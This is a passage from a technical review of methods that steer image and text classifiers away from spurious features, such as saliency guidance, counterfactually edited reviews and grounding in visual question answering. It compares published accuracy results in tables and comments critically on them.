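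Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, supplied the missing information as a label. They train one classifier to predict the class and another to predict the confounder, such as the background, and compute a Grad-CAM map for each. The loss is

ℓ(class) + λ₁ ℓ(confounder) + λ₂ · similarity of the two maps

If both classifiers highlight the lake, the last term is large, and the class network has to look elsewhere.

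The hardest test was Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which the pairing of breeds and backgrounds changes between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 54.9% with standard training and 66.3% with the best version of eX2L, though the standard deviation was 8.7 points. Accuracy depended heavily on the measure of similarity, ranging from 38.0% to 66.3% across the five versions, and the average was slightly below standard training.

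Much of eX2L's success on Waterbirds came from showing the network each group equally often. In a preliminary run with one similarity measure, this balanced sampling raised worst-group validation accuracy from 18.1% to 85.7%. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, reached 86.0% on the test set with the same sampling. The best version of eX2L reached 87.5%, so the saliency penalty probably added little.

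On CelebA, eX2L only matched GroupDRO. Hair colour and gender involve some of the same pixels, so penalizing overlap can also suppress the core feature.

### When the masks are wrong

Hong and colleagues argue that poor masks can be worse than none. They replaced ALIGN's learned masks with those from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines regions whether or not they matter for the task. In one of their examples, SAM selected the surroundings instead of the dogs. They also tested using each pixel's brightness as the mask. The table shows accuracy on four photo collections, with training and testing on the same collection.

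| Source of masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| SAM | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned masker | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that SAM masks did better than no guidance, but accuracy fell on all four collections. On wildlife photographs, SAM masks raised accuracy at two camera locations and lowered it at two others.

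The brightness masks contain no deliberate information about the object, yet they beat SAM masks on six of the eight datasets and matched the learned masks on VOC2007. Much of guidance's effect here may therefore have little to do with where the object is. The learned masks gained at most 1.3 points over no guidance on these four collections, and without a measure of variation between runs, it is hard to know whether such differences are real.

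Yang's classifier was little affected by a different kind of error. Inverting 15% of the training maps, so that they highlighted the background, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 only from 84.8% to 84.0%. These errors were scattered and left most of the maps correct, whereas a segmentation model that tends to select scenery instead of dogs will repeat the same mistake across many images. Yang acknowledges that a classifier may inherit systematic errors from the model that supplies its maps.

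Koebler and colleagues measured how often a cluster that the critic rejected contained part of the hospital tag and how this affected the knee classifier.

| Critic and type of region | Rejected clusters that contained the tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, saliency clusters | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o, saliency clusters | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5, saliency clusters | 100% | 20 points |
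| GPT-4o, SAM regions | 87% | 11 points |

More accurate verdicts came with larger gains, but the standard deviations were 2 to 9 points. SAM regions did worse at the same verdict accuracy because SAM often put the tag and the knee in one region, so rejecting the tag also penalised the knee. The 9-point gain with GPT-4o-mini is surprising because most of the clusters it rejected did not contain the tag. Some of the benefit may come from penalising gradients almost anywhere, which a run with random verdicts could have tested.

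### What each method needs

| Method | What people supply | What else it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | Boxes, on as few as 1% of images | A saliency method that training can differentiate |
| Salient ImageNet | About 50,000 judgements for 1,000 classes | An adversarially trained network |
| R4RR | The name of the object and a list of background words | A vision-language model to make the maps |
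| Verdicts on saliency clusters | A short description of each class | A vision-language model to judge 256 to 1,024 images |
| Concept masks | Class names | A language model and a segmentation model |
| ALIGN | Class labels only | A second small network |
| eX2L | A confounder label for every image | A second classifier and about twice the training time |

ALIGN needs the least human labour, but it is the only one of these methods with no information about which features are core. The vision-language methods get this information from a model that has already learned what a bird or a knee looks like. They should work best on familiar objects and worst in specialised fields, where experts may find it hard to describe what they look for. eX2L needs no masks, but someone must know the confounder in advance and label it. With those labels, a user could instead train with GroupDRO, which takes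 about half as long.

For a small project with a known object, few methods take less work than drawing boxes on a few dozen images. This requires no outside model, and the energy loss still works when the boxes are drawn carelessly.

### Results on photographs that nobody edited

Gains on natural photographs are smaller and less consistent than those on Waterbirds. On VOC and COCO, where the training and test photographs come from the same source, Rao and colleagues mostly found that guidance improved the placement of saliency but lowered accuracy. F1 rose for some guided networks, by up to 1.4 points.

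A fairer test is to train on one collection of photographs and test on another. Hong and colleagues did this for all 12 pairings of their four collections. ALIGN was the best of five methods in eight pairings but worse than standard training in the other four. Its accuracy averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for standard training. Results for individual pairings ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

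Yang tested R4RR on photographs of five cuts of red meat. The training images contain wrong labels and distracting sauces, and the test images are cleaner. R4RR raised accuracy on the worst class from 48.0% to 60.9%, and average accuracy from 67.3% to 73.2%. A simple classifier on frozen CLIP features, trained without any guidance, had a higher average accuracy (76.6%) but a lower accuracy on the worst class (54.0%).

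Elisha and colleagues obtained the strongest results on natural photographs. Besides ImageNet-A, they used ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. They also repeated the fine-tuning with plain outlines of the object instead of concept masks.

| Masks for fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
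| Object outlines | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

Plain outlines account for most of the gain on both shifted sets. The extra two points from concepts on ImageNet-A are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the concept method 24.1%, the same as for plain outlines. Elisha and colleagues report that outlines from a segmentation model prompted with the class name worked about as well as human ones, so a user could skip the list of concepts and lose little on these tests.

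The part of the loss that discourages relevance outside the mask contributed most. Removing it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the part that encourages relevance inside the mask made no difference there. This fits Ross and colleagues' decision in 2017 to penalise only irrelevant features.

Accuracy also improved on classes that were not in the fine-tuning set. Averaged over four networks, it rose on ImageNet-A by 8.0 points for these classes and 7.3 points for the others, and on ObjectNet by 6.5 and 6.1 points. The networks therefore seem to have learned something general about ignoring backgrounds, though they still misclassified about three-quarters of the ImageNet-A photographs.

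## Film reviews rewritten to reverse their label

The words that carry the opinion in a film review depend on each other, so they are harder to isolate than a dog in a photograph, which a box can separate from the lawn behind it. Hiding "not" in "not boring", for example, reverses the meaning instead of removing it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to rewrite reviews to reverse their label instead of marking words in them. A rewritten review is a counterfactual input, like a bird photograph with the bird replaced, except that it clearly belongs to the opposite class.

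### The smallest edit that changes the verdict

Crowd workers revised 2,500 reviews sampled from the film website IMDb, half of them positive and half negative. They changed each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, added qualifiers, changed star ratings, and put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. This gave 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it.

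Here is an invented pair:

- Negative: "A horror film with a dull script."
- Positive: "A horror film with a gripping script."

Suppose 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as evidence of a negative review. If people rewrite all 100 to reverse their labels but keep "horror", which they can do without identifying it as spurious, the training set gains 70 positive and 30 negative reviews with the word. There are now 100 of each, so "horror" alone no longer predicts the label, while "dull" still predicts a negative review.

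Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews gave large negative weights to "horror" and "script" and a large positive weight to "romantic". These words stopped being predictive when Kaushik and colleagues combined the original and revised reviews.

They then tested each kind of classifier on both kinds of review. The table shows results for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier based on word frequencies, and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

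| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Training the SVM on eleven times as much ordinary data raised its accuracy on revised reviews by only 10 points, while adding 1,700 revised reviews raised it by 36. But this test favours training on revised reviews, because the same pool of workers wrote the revised reviews for both training and testing, and probably had similar habits. Reviews from elsewhere are a fairer test. The next table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 original and 1,700 revised reviews, so the amount of training data is the same.

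| Test set | SVM, original only | SVM, both kinds | BERT, original only | BERT, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Training on the mixed data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of classifier and three test sets. Some of the largest gains are less certain because these test sets did not have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When a later paper by some of the same researchers balanced them, the gain on Amazon for naive Bayes, another classifier based on word frequencies, shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3, although the SVM's grew from 2.4 to 4.8.

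Rewriting also leaves traces, as infilling does in photographs. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so a network could learn a separate rule for each kind, a concern Kaushik and colleagues raised. The gains on other websites suggest that the networks didn't rely entirely on such separate rules, but they don't rule it out.

### Adding noise to the edited words, and to all the others

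Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain these gains with a linear model. A core feature x₁ determines y, and an irrelevant feature x₂ shares a hidden cause with x₁. If the model sees x₁ exactly, least squares gives x₂ no weight. If it sees x₁ with noise, x₂ contains a useful hint about the true x₁ and gets some weight. With every coefficient and every other variance set to 1, and noise of variance s on x₁, the weights are

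w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and w₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. Adding noise of variance s to x₁ changes them to 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1 and makes them equal at s = 3. Noise on x₂ has the opposite effect. At s = 1, adding noise of variance 3 to x₂ changes the weights to 0.64 and 0.07. The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data represents words imperfectly, which acts like noise on x₁.

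This suggests a test of whether a set of words is core. If they are, replacing them with random words in the training reviews and retraining should lower accuracy, especially on reviews from other websites. Replacing all the other words instead should lower accuracy on those websites less, and might even raise it.

Kaushik and colleagues ran this test on the words that people had edited, on words that received high attention weights in a recurrent network, and on words picked by a gradient-based saliency map. The table shows accuracy on Yelp after they replaced every word in a group. Without replacement, the SVM scored 79.9% and BERT 83.7%.

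| Who or what chose the words | SVM, chosen words replaced | SVM, all others replaced | BERT, chosen words replaced | BERT, all others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.5% | 81.4% | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| Attention | 75.9% | 74.4% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| Saliency map | 72.2% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 53.1% |

The SVM results for the human edits fit the prediction well. Replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by 11 points on IMDb and 28 on Yelp, while replacing all the other words lowered it by 10 points on IMDb and slightly raised it on Yelp. BERT lost accuracy either way, but much more when the edited words were replaced.

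With the saliency map, BERT showed the reverse pattern. Its accuracy fell by only one point without the highlighted words, but almost to chance without the rest. This may be partly because the methods selected different numbers of words, and replacing more of a review does more damage. BERT's accuracy without noise also looks too low. It was 82.2% on revised reviews, but over 91% in five of the six conditions with 10% noise, which is hard to explain unless the run without noise went badly.

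Even so, the result is a reason not to choose edits with a saliency map, since the map may highlight "horror". If a program then changes "horror" to "comedy" and reverses the label, a classifier trained on the new pair learns that genre determines whether a review is positive. The noise test is only indirect evidence for this, because it didn't involve training a classifier on such edits.

The researchers trained classifiers on edits from four automatic style-transfer programs, which try to reverse a sentence's sentiment while keeping its content. Across four classifiers and three test sets, adding these edits worked better than adding the same amount of ordinary reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons. Adding human edits worked better in all 12 comparisons.

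### Core features that nobody edits

People asked to reverse a review's label with the smallest possible edit will change only one thing. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a linear model to argue that this teaches a classifier to neglect every core feature the editors left unchanged.

In this numerical version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times its own mean, plus independent noise of variance 1. The means are 0.6 for core feature A, 0.8 for core feature B, and 1 for the spurious feature S. An editor reverses the label by moving A from around 0.6 to around −0.6 and leaves B and S unchanged.

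In the combined data, half of the examples labelled positive are originals, with B around 0.8, and the other half are rewritten negatives, which still have B around −0.8. B therefore averages zero across the examples labelled positive, and the same is true of those labelled negative. This makes B as useless as S for predicting the label, even though B is a core feature.

Least squares weights each feature that still predicts the label by its mean divided by a common divisor. The divisor is 1 plus the sum of the squared means of all such features, which is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 3 with the original data and 1.36 when only A is edited.

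| Training data | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Edits to A and B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to A only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Edits to B only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 |

The error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's output (second row), on test data where S is pure noise. Editing only A removes the spurious feature but gives a worse model than no editing, while editing only B, the stronger core feature, gives a better one.

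More generally, suppose the squared means of the core features add up to 1, as do those of the spurious features, and let m be the squared mean of the edited core features. The error with partial edits is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)), which exceeds 1/6 when m is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, but partial edits do harm in fewer cases than they state.

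### Does variety in the edits matter in practice?

The main test of the idea was natural language inference, in which a classifier labels a hypothesis sentence as following from a premise sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. An editor can turn the hypothesis "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", assuming the premise mentions only a meal, or by changing "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on the first kind of edit may learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

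Kaushik and colleagues collected such edits in 2019 for SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs. Joshi and He sorted them by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline used the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Edits in the training data | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
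|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved results on the insertion test but worsened them on the other two, as the linear model predicts. Training on replaced phrases worked better across types, probably because the category is so broad. The negation test has only 80 examples, so small differences on it mean little.

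The harm depends on the share of edits in the training set. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, the classifier trained on insertions matched or slightly beat the baseline on all three tests. Edits made up about 7% of the training data in their experiments on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. There, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit they tested, but training on negations lowered accuracy on word swaps from 65.8% to 63.2%.

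They also tested the classifiers on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from more varied sources. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as the training data covered more types of edit. Collecting more edits of the same types was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI pairs did better than edited ones. BERT scored 60.2% with the SNLI edits and 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary data. RoBERTa had more pretraining, so it may already learn from ordinary pairs what the edits were supposed to teach.

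Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* and got a different result. In their runs, edited data generally beat the same amount of original data, except with a small recurrent network on natural language inference. So it isn't settled whether human edits are better than more ordinary data on this task.

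Editing strengthened some spurious correlations. In ordinary SNLI pairs, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction, partly because the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Editors also used negation, so contradictions made up an even larger share of these hypotheses in the edited data. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation word but isn't a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training pairs to 55.7% with edited ones. On artificial sentences with irrelevant negations, it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

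The edits also strengthened the link between a hypothesis reusing the premise's words and following from the premise. Classifiers trained on either kind of data got less than 10% right on a test where that link fails, so any effect of the stronger link on accuracy is hard to see.

Fan and colleagues tried to recover the neglected features without collecting new edits by adding two terms to the loss. The first treats originals and edits as two environments and penalises the network unless the same output layer suits both. The originals still contain the unedited core features, so this should stop training from discarding them. The second makes the internal representations of a review's two versions more similar in the part that has no effect on the prediction.

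With human edits, the two terms raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on outside reviews from 91.6% to 93.0%, and on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. With automatic edits, they raised accuracy on outside reviews from 81.6% to 87.5% for one set of edits and from 83.8% to 88.8% for another. Both results were still below the 90.3% reached by training on the original reviews with no edits and no extra terms, so a user who had only these automatic edits would have done better without them.

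### Editing by guessing the likeliest context

An editor can also misread the text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider edits that change a spurious feature but keep the label, which this report calls factual inputs. The edits are meant to produce invariance, meaning that the classifier's internal representation stays the same whatever value the spurious feature takes.

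Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful, with the reviewer's liking for the product as the spurious feature. Most reviewers are straightforward, but 10% are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike. An editor who sees a positive tone will assume that the reviewer liked the product and write a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer would have written in a neutral tone if they had liked the product, so the classifier has no positive and neutral versions of that review to compare.

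This story is weaker than it looks, because a neutral review in the training data would fill the gap. Under the paper's definitions, the editor would recognise that a sarcastic reviewer wrote the neutral review and would produce a positive version. The numerical example in the paper's proof doesn't have this problem.

Let the input be x = z + 2u. The spurious feature z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden context u is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The possible inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. An input of 1 has two possible origins:

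- z = −1 and u = 1, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Changing z to 1 gives x = 3.
- z = 1 and u = 0, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Changing z to −1 gives x = −1.

An editor who guesses the likelier origin always turns 1 into 3, 3 into 1, −1 into −3, and −3 into −1. Training on these edits teaches the classifier that 1 and 3 are equivalent, and that −1 and −3 are, but no edit connects the two pairs. The less likely origin would connect them, so full invariance requires the same representation for all four inputs. A classifier can therefore be consistent with every edit in its training data and still depend on the spurious feature.

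The proof shows that guessing can fail, but not how often, and Mouli and colleagues ran no experiment with real editors. They suggest giving annotators several plausible contexts, or sampling contexts according to their probability, so that some edits follow the less obvious reading.

### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits cheaper, and they can also make them more varied. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, used GPT-3, a large language model, in two steps:

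1. A search model looks through about eight million sentences from film and business reviews for ones related to the original but with the opposite sentiment. It learns to do this from the 2019 human edits.
2. GPT-3 receives the original review, a list of words from the retrieved sentences, the instructions that the human editors had followed, and four worked examples. It then writes a lightly edited review with the opposite label.

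The retrieved words are meant to get GPT-3 to make less obvious changes than adding "not". Dixit and colleagues added edited versions of 1,700 reviews to the full IMDb training set and fine-tuned DeBERTa, another pretrained language model. As a control, they added the same number of ordinary film reviews from Amazon.

| Added to the training set | Twitter posts | Single sentences from film reviews | Yelp | IMDb reviews revised by people |
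|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary Amazon reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits, no retrieved words | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

CORE beat the control by 17.6 points on single sentences, but about 11 of those points come from the control doing worse than training with no added reviews. Adding 7% more reviews with correct labels shouldn't normally lower the score that much, and reviews from IMDb itself would have been a better comparison. CORE's 6.2-point gain over adding nothing is the safer figure. Yelp isn't a fully independent test for CORE, since the search collection included Yelp reviews.

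Dixit and colleagues checked 100 of the generated reviews and found that 41% had the wrong label. Errors this common are usually a bad sign for training data, but the classifier still improved, which they credit to the variety of the edits. Training on the same texts with shuffled labels would have shown how much of the gain comes from reversing the verdict and how much from new vocabulary.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) also uses a language model to make more than minimal edits, while keeping each rewritten review similar to the original. In some settings, training on these reviews improved sentiment classifiers more than training on human-edited ones did.

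Dixit and colleagues had a better control for natural language inference. They added about 9,500 examples to MNLI, either CORE edits or human-checked pairs from another dataset, WaNLI. On HANS, which tests whether classifiers rely on shared words, accuracy was 68.2% with no additions, 70.9% with the WaNLI pairs and 72.6% with CORE. On SNLI, the WaNLI pairs did better, with 84.9% against 84.3% for CORE. Generated edits were about as useful on this task as the same amount of good ordinary data.

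Training with GPT-3 edits made without retrieved words gave 64.4% accuracy on HANS, lower than training with no added edits. Those edits used negation about twice as often as CORE's (1,400 times compared with 691), much as the human editors had used "not".

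## Testing whether human highlights are what helps in text and visual question answering

A person can highlight the words that justify a review's label instead of rewriting the review, and a term in the loss can then push the network's saliency towards those words. Training with random highlights shows whether any gain in accuracy comes from what people marked. The most direct tests come from visual question answering, where a network is given a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a long list.

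### A test where the usual answers change

In visual question answering, the wording of the question is often a spurious feature. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, point out that networks tend to answer "how many" questions with "2" and "what color is" questions with "white", whatever the picture shows. Answering this way raises a network's score on an ordinary test set.

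They therefore rearranged two existing datasets into VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions by their first few words and correct answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. For example, all the "what color is" questions with the answer "white" might go into the training set, and those with the answer "black" into the test set. The photographs in both sets come from the same source, and nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training.

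Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scores 32.1% on the original VQA v2 dataset and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. A network that won a 2016 competition dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%.

The shift is extreme, especially for yes-or-no questions. If all the "no" answers for one type of question are in the training set, every test question of that type has the answer "yes". A network can therefore improve a lot on the test by giving its usual answers less often, even if it uses the picture no better than before.

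### Ranking image regions as people do

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to rank the regions of a photograph in the same order as people do. It used an existing collection of 40,554 human attention maps, covering about 6% of the dataset. People had made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it.

An object detector divides each photograph into regions. The human score for a region is a/(a + b), where a is the map's average intensity inside the region and b is the average outside. The network's score is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. For every pair of regions that the network and people rank in opposite orders, the loss adds the difference between the network's two scores.

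Suppose the human scores are 0.9 for a baseball bat, 0.6 for the player and 0.2 for a fence, while the network's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The network wrongly ranks the bat below the player, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and below the fence, which adds 0.2. It ranks the player and the fence in the right order, which adds nothing, so the loss is 0.5. Selvaraju and colleagues combined this loss with the ordinary loss for answering questions.

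HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which control how much each image region contributes to a later layer, instead of to its gradient scores gave 39.4%. To see why, Selvaraju and colleagues hid regions one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. The effect's size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

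Most of HINT's improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on counting questions and rose by only 2.9 points on the rest.

### Irrelevant and random highlights work as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated HINT with uninformative highlights. They also tested SCR, a related method that penalises the network when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than the important ones do.

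They created the irrelevant highlights by replacing each human score s with 1 − s, so that training favoured the regions people had ignored. They created the random highlights by drawing each score between 0 and 1, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

| Highlights | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
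|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The content of the highlights made almost no difference to overall test accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that both methods work by regularisation, which makes the network fit its training data less closely. It then gives the usual answers less often, which helps when those answers are wrong in the test. On the original dataset, where the usual answers remain useful, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small gain on that dataset, but they had continued ordinary training on the whole dataset while applying HINT to the examples with human maps.

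To test this conclusion, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the highlights with a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(p, answer) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a loss that treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Using this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on the test, about the same as HINT and SCR.

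The formula alone doesn't explain the gain, because minimising this loss doesn't change how the answers rank. If an answer is correct with probability q, the score that minimises the loss is q/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the ideal score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 for a usual answer and from 0.1 to 0.05 for a rare one. The gain must therefore come from how the weights change during the short extra training, which is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it.

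Although the totals were equal, the results differed by type of question. With SCR, random highlights scored 74.7% on yes-or-no questions and human highlights 70.3%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, human highlights scored 48.0% and random ones 45.1%. The content of the highlights may therefore have mattered a little on these questions, but human highlights beat standard training there by only 0.8 points.

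### VisFIS: random highlights make things worse

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, responded with a method that uses the highlights in more ways. Let xₑ be the input with only the important regions left in place, xᵤ the input with only the unimportant ones, and s the saliency map. VisFIS adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

- **Sufficiency:** −log p(y | xₑ), which is small when the network can answer correctly from the important regions alone.
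- **Uncertainty:** the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and p(· | xᵤ), which is zero when the network gives every answer the same probability.
- **Invariance:** Σ|sⱼ| over the unimportant regions, which discourages saliency there.
- **Plausibility:** a reward for cosine similarity between the saliency map and the human highlights.

They tested it on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which have real photographs. The shift between training and test data is milder than in VQA-CP. For each type of question, 80% of the examples go to one side of the split and 20% to the other, so no answer disappears entirely. On VQA-HAT they left out yes-or-no and counting questions, because unlearning a bias can easily improve accuracy on these. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test sets.

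| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answering with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, human highlights | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS also improved accuracy on test data without the shift, by 1.2 to 3 points. Forgetting the usual answers would not do that.

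The random control is harsher here than in the HINT experiments, because the uncertainty term trains the network to give uncertain answers on inputs that may show the right object. The second row is a fairer comparison for judging how much the highlights add. On CLEVR-XAI, hiding random regions accounts for 2.3 points of the 7-point gain, so about a third of the gain needs no human information.

Each of the four terms helped when used alone on CLEVR-XAI. Plausibility helped most, raising shifted accuracy to 41.6%. But the full method's saliency maps agreed less with people than standard training's did (rank correlation of 0.23 versus 0.29). Accuracy and overlap had also not improved together on chest X-rays.

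Ying and colleagues attribute this mismatch to differences in how faithful the saliency maps are. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed the regions with the highest saliency and recorded how much the network's confidence changed. They then sorted about four million predictions by the faithfulness of their maps. For the most faithful maps, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with people and about 12.5% of the time when it disagreed most. For the least faithful maps, agreement with people was essentially unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a faithful map agree more with people would correct a wrong answer.

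### Highlights that point at the wrong object

HINT may also have failed because the human highlights were often wrong by the time they reached the network. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly recognised everything relevant in only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, the highlight trains the network to rely on "horse" when answering "cow".

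The usual way of transferring highlights to detected objects adds more errors because it marks any object that overlaps the right location. On average, more than half of the objects it marked were irrelevant.

Reich and Schultz described each object with word vectors for its name and attributes, which let them correct or insert the relevant objects during training. They then compared highlights matched by location alone with highlights matched by both location and content. The table shows accuracy under distribution shift on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

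| Training objects and highlights | No highlights | HINT | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects, matched by location | 55.9% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| Corrected objects, matched by location | 62.5% | 63.4% | 66.4% |
| Corrected objects, matched by location and content | 62.5% | 64.2% | 68.8% |

The last two rows use the same training objects, so the extra 2.4 points for VisFIS come from the better highlights. HINT gained much less. Correcting the objects, with no highlights in the loss, helped more than either method did.

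There was no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Its questions often require common sense, and the available annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, so it is harder to identify which objects are needed to answer a question. The case for human highlights is therefore strongest when a question refers to particular objects and the annotations identify them precisely.

### Matching word saliency to human highlights

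For text, the usual method adds an explanation loss that compares each word's saliency r̂ with a human highlight r, which is 1 for an important word and 0 for any other:

L = classification loss + λ · (1/n) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

Suppose a person highlights only "dull" in "a dull horror film", and the network's saliency for the four words is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. If the highlighted word counts as 1 and the others as 0, the mean absolute difference between highlights and saliency is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.35. If saliency drops to 0.1 for "horror" and rises to 0.8 for "dull", the mean difference falls to 0.125. Unlike Ross and colleagues' 2017 penalty, this loss also pushes saliency up on the highlighted words.

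In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six versions of this loss and three ways of computing saliency. They trained a language model on short extracts from film reviews and tested it on reviews from other sources. The table shows accuracy with the loss above, averaged over three runs.

| Saliency method used in training | Short film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
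| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention in the top layer | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Input times gradient | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
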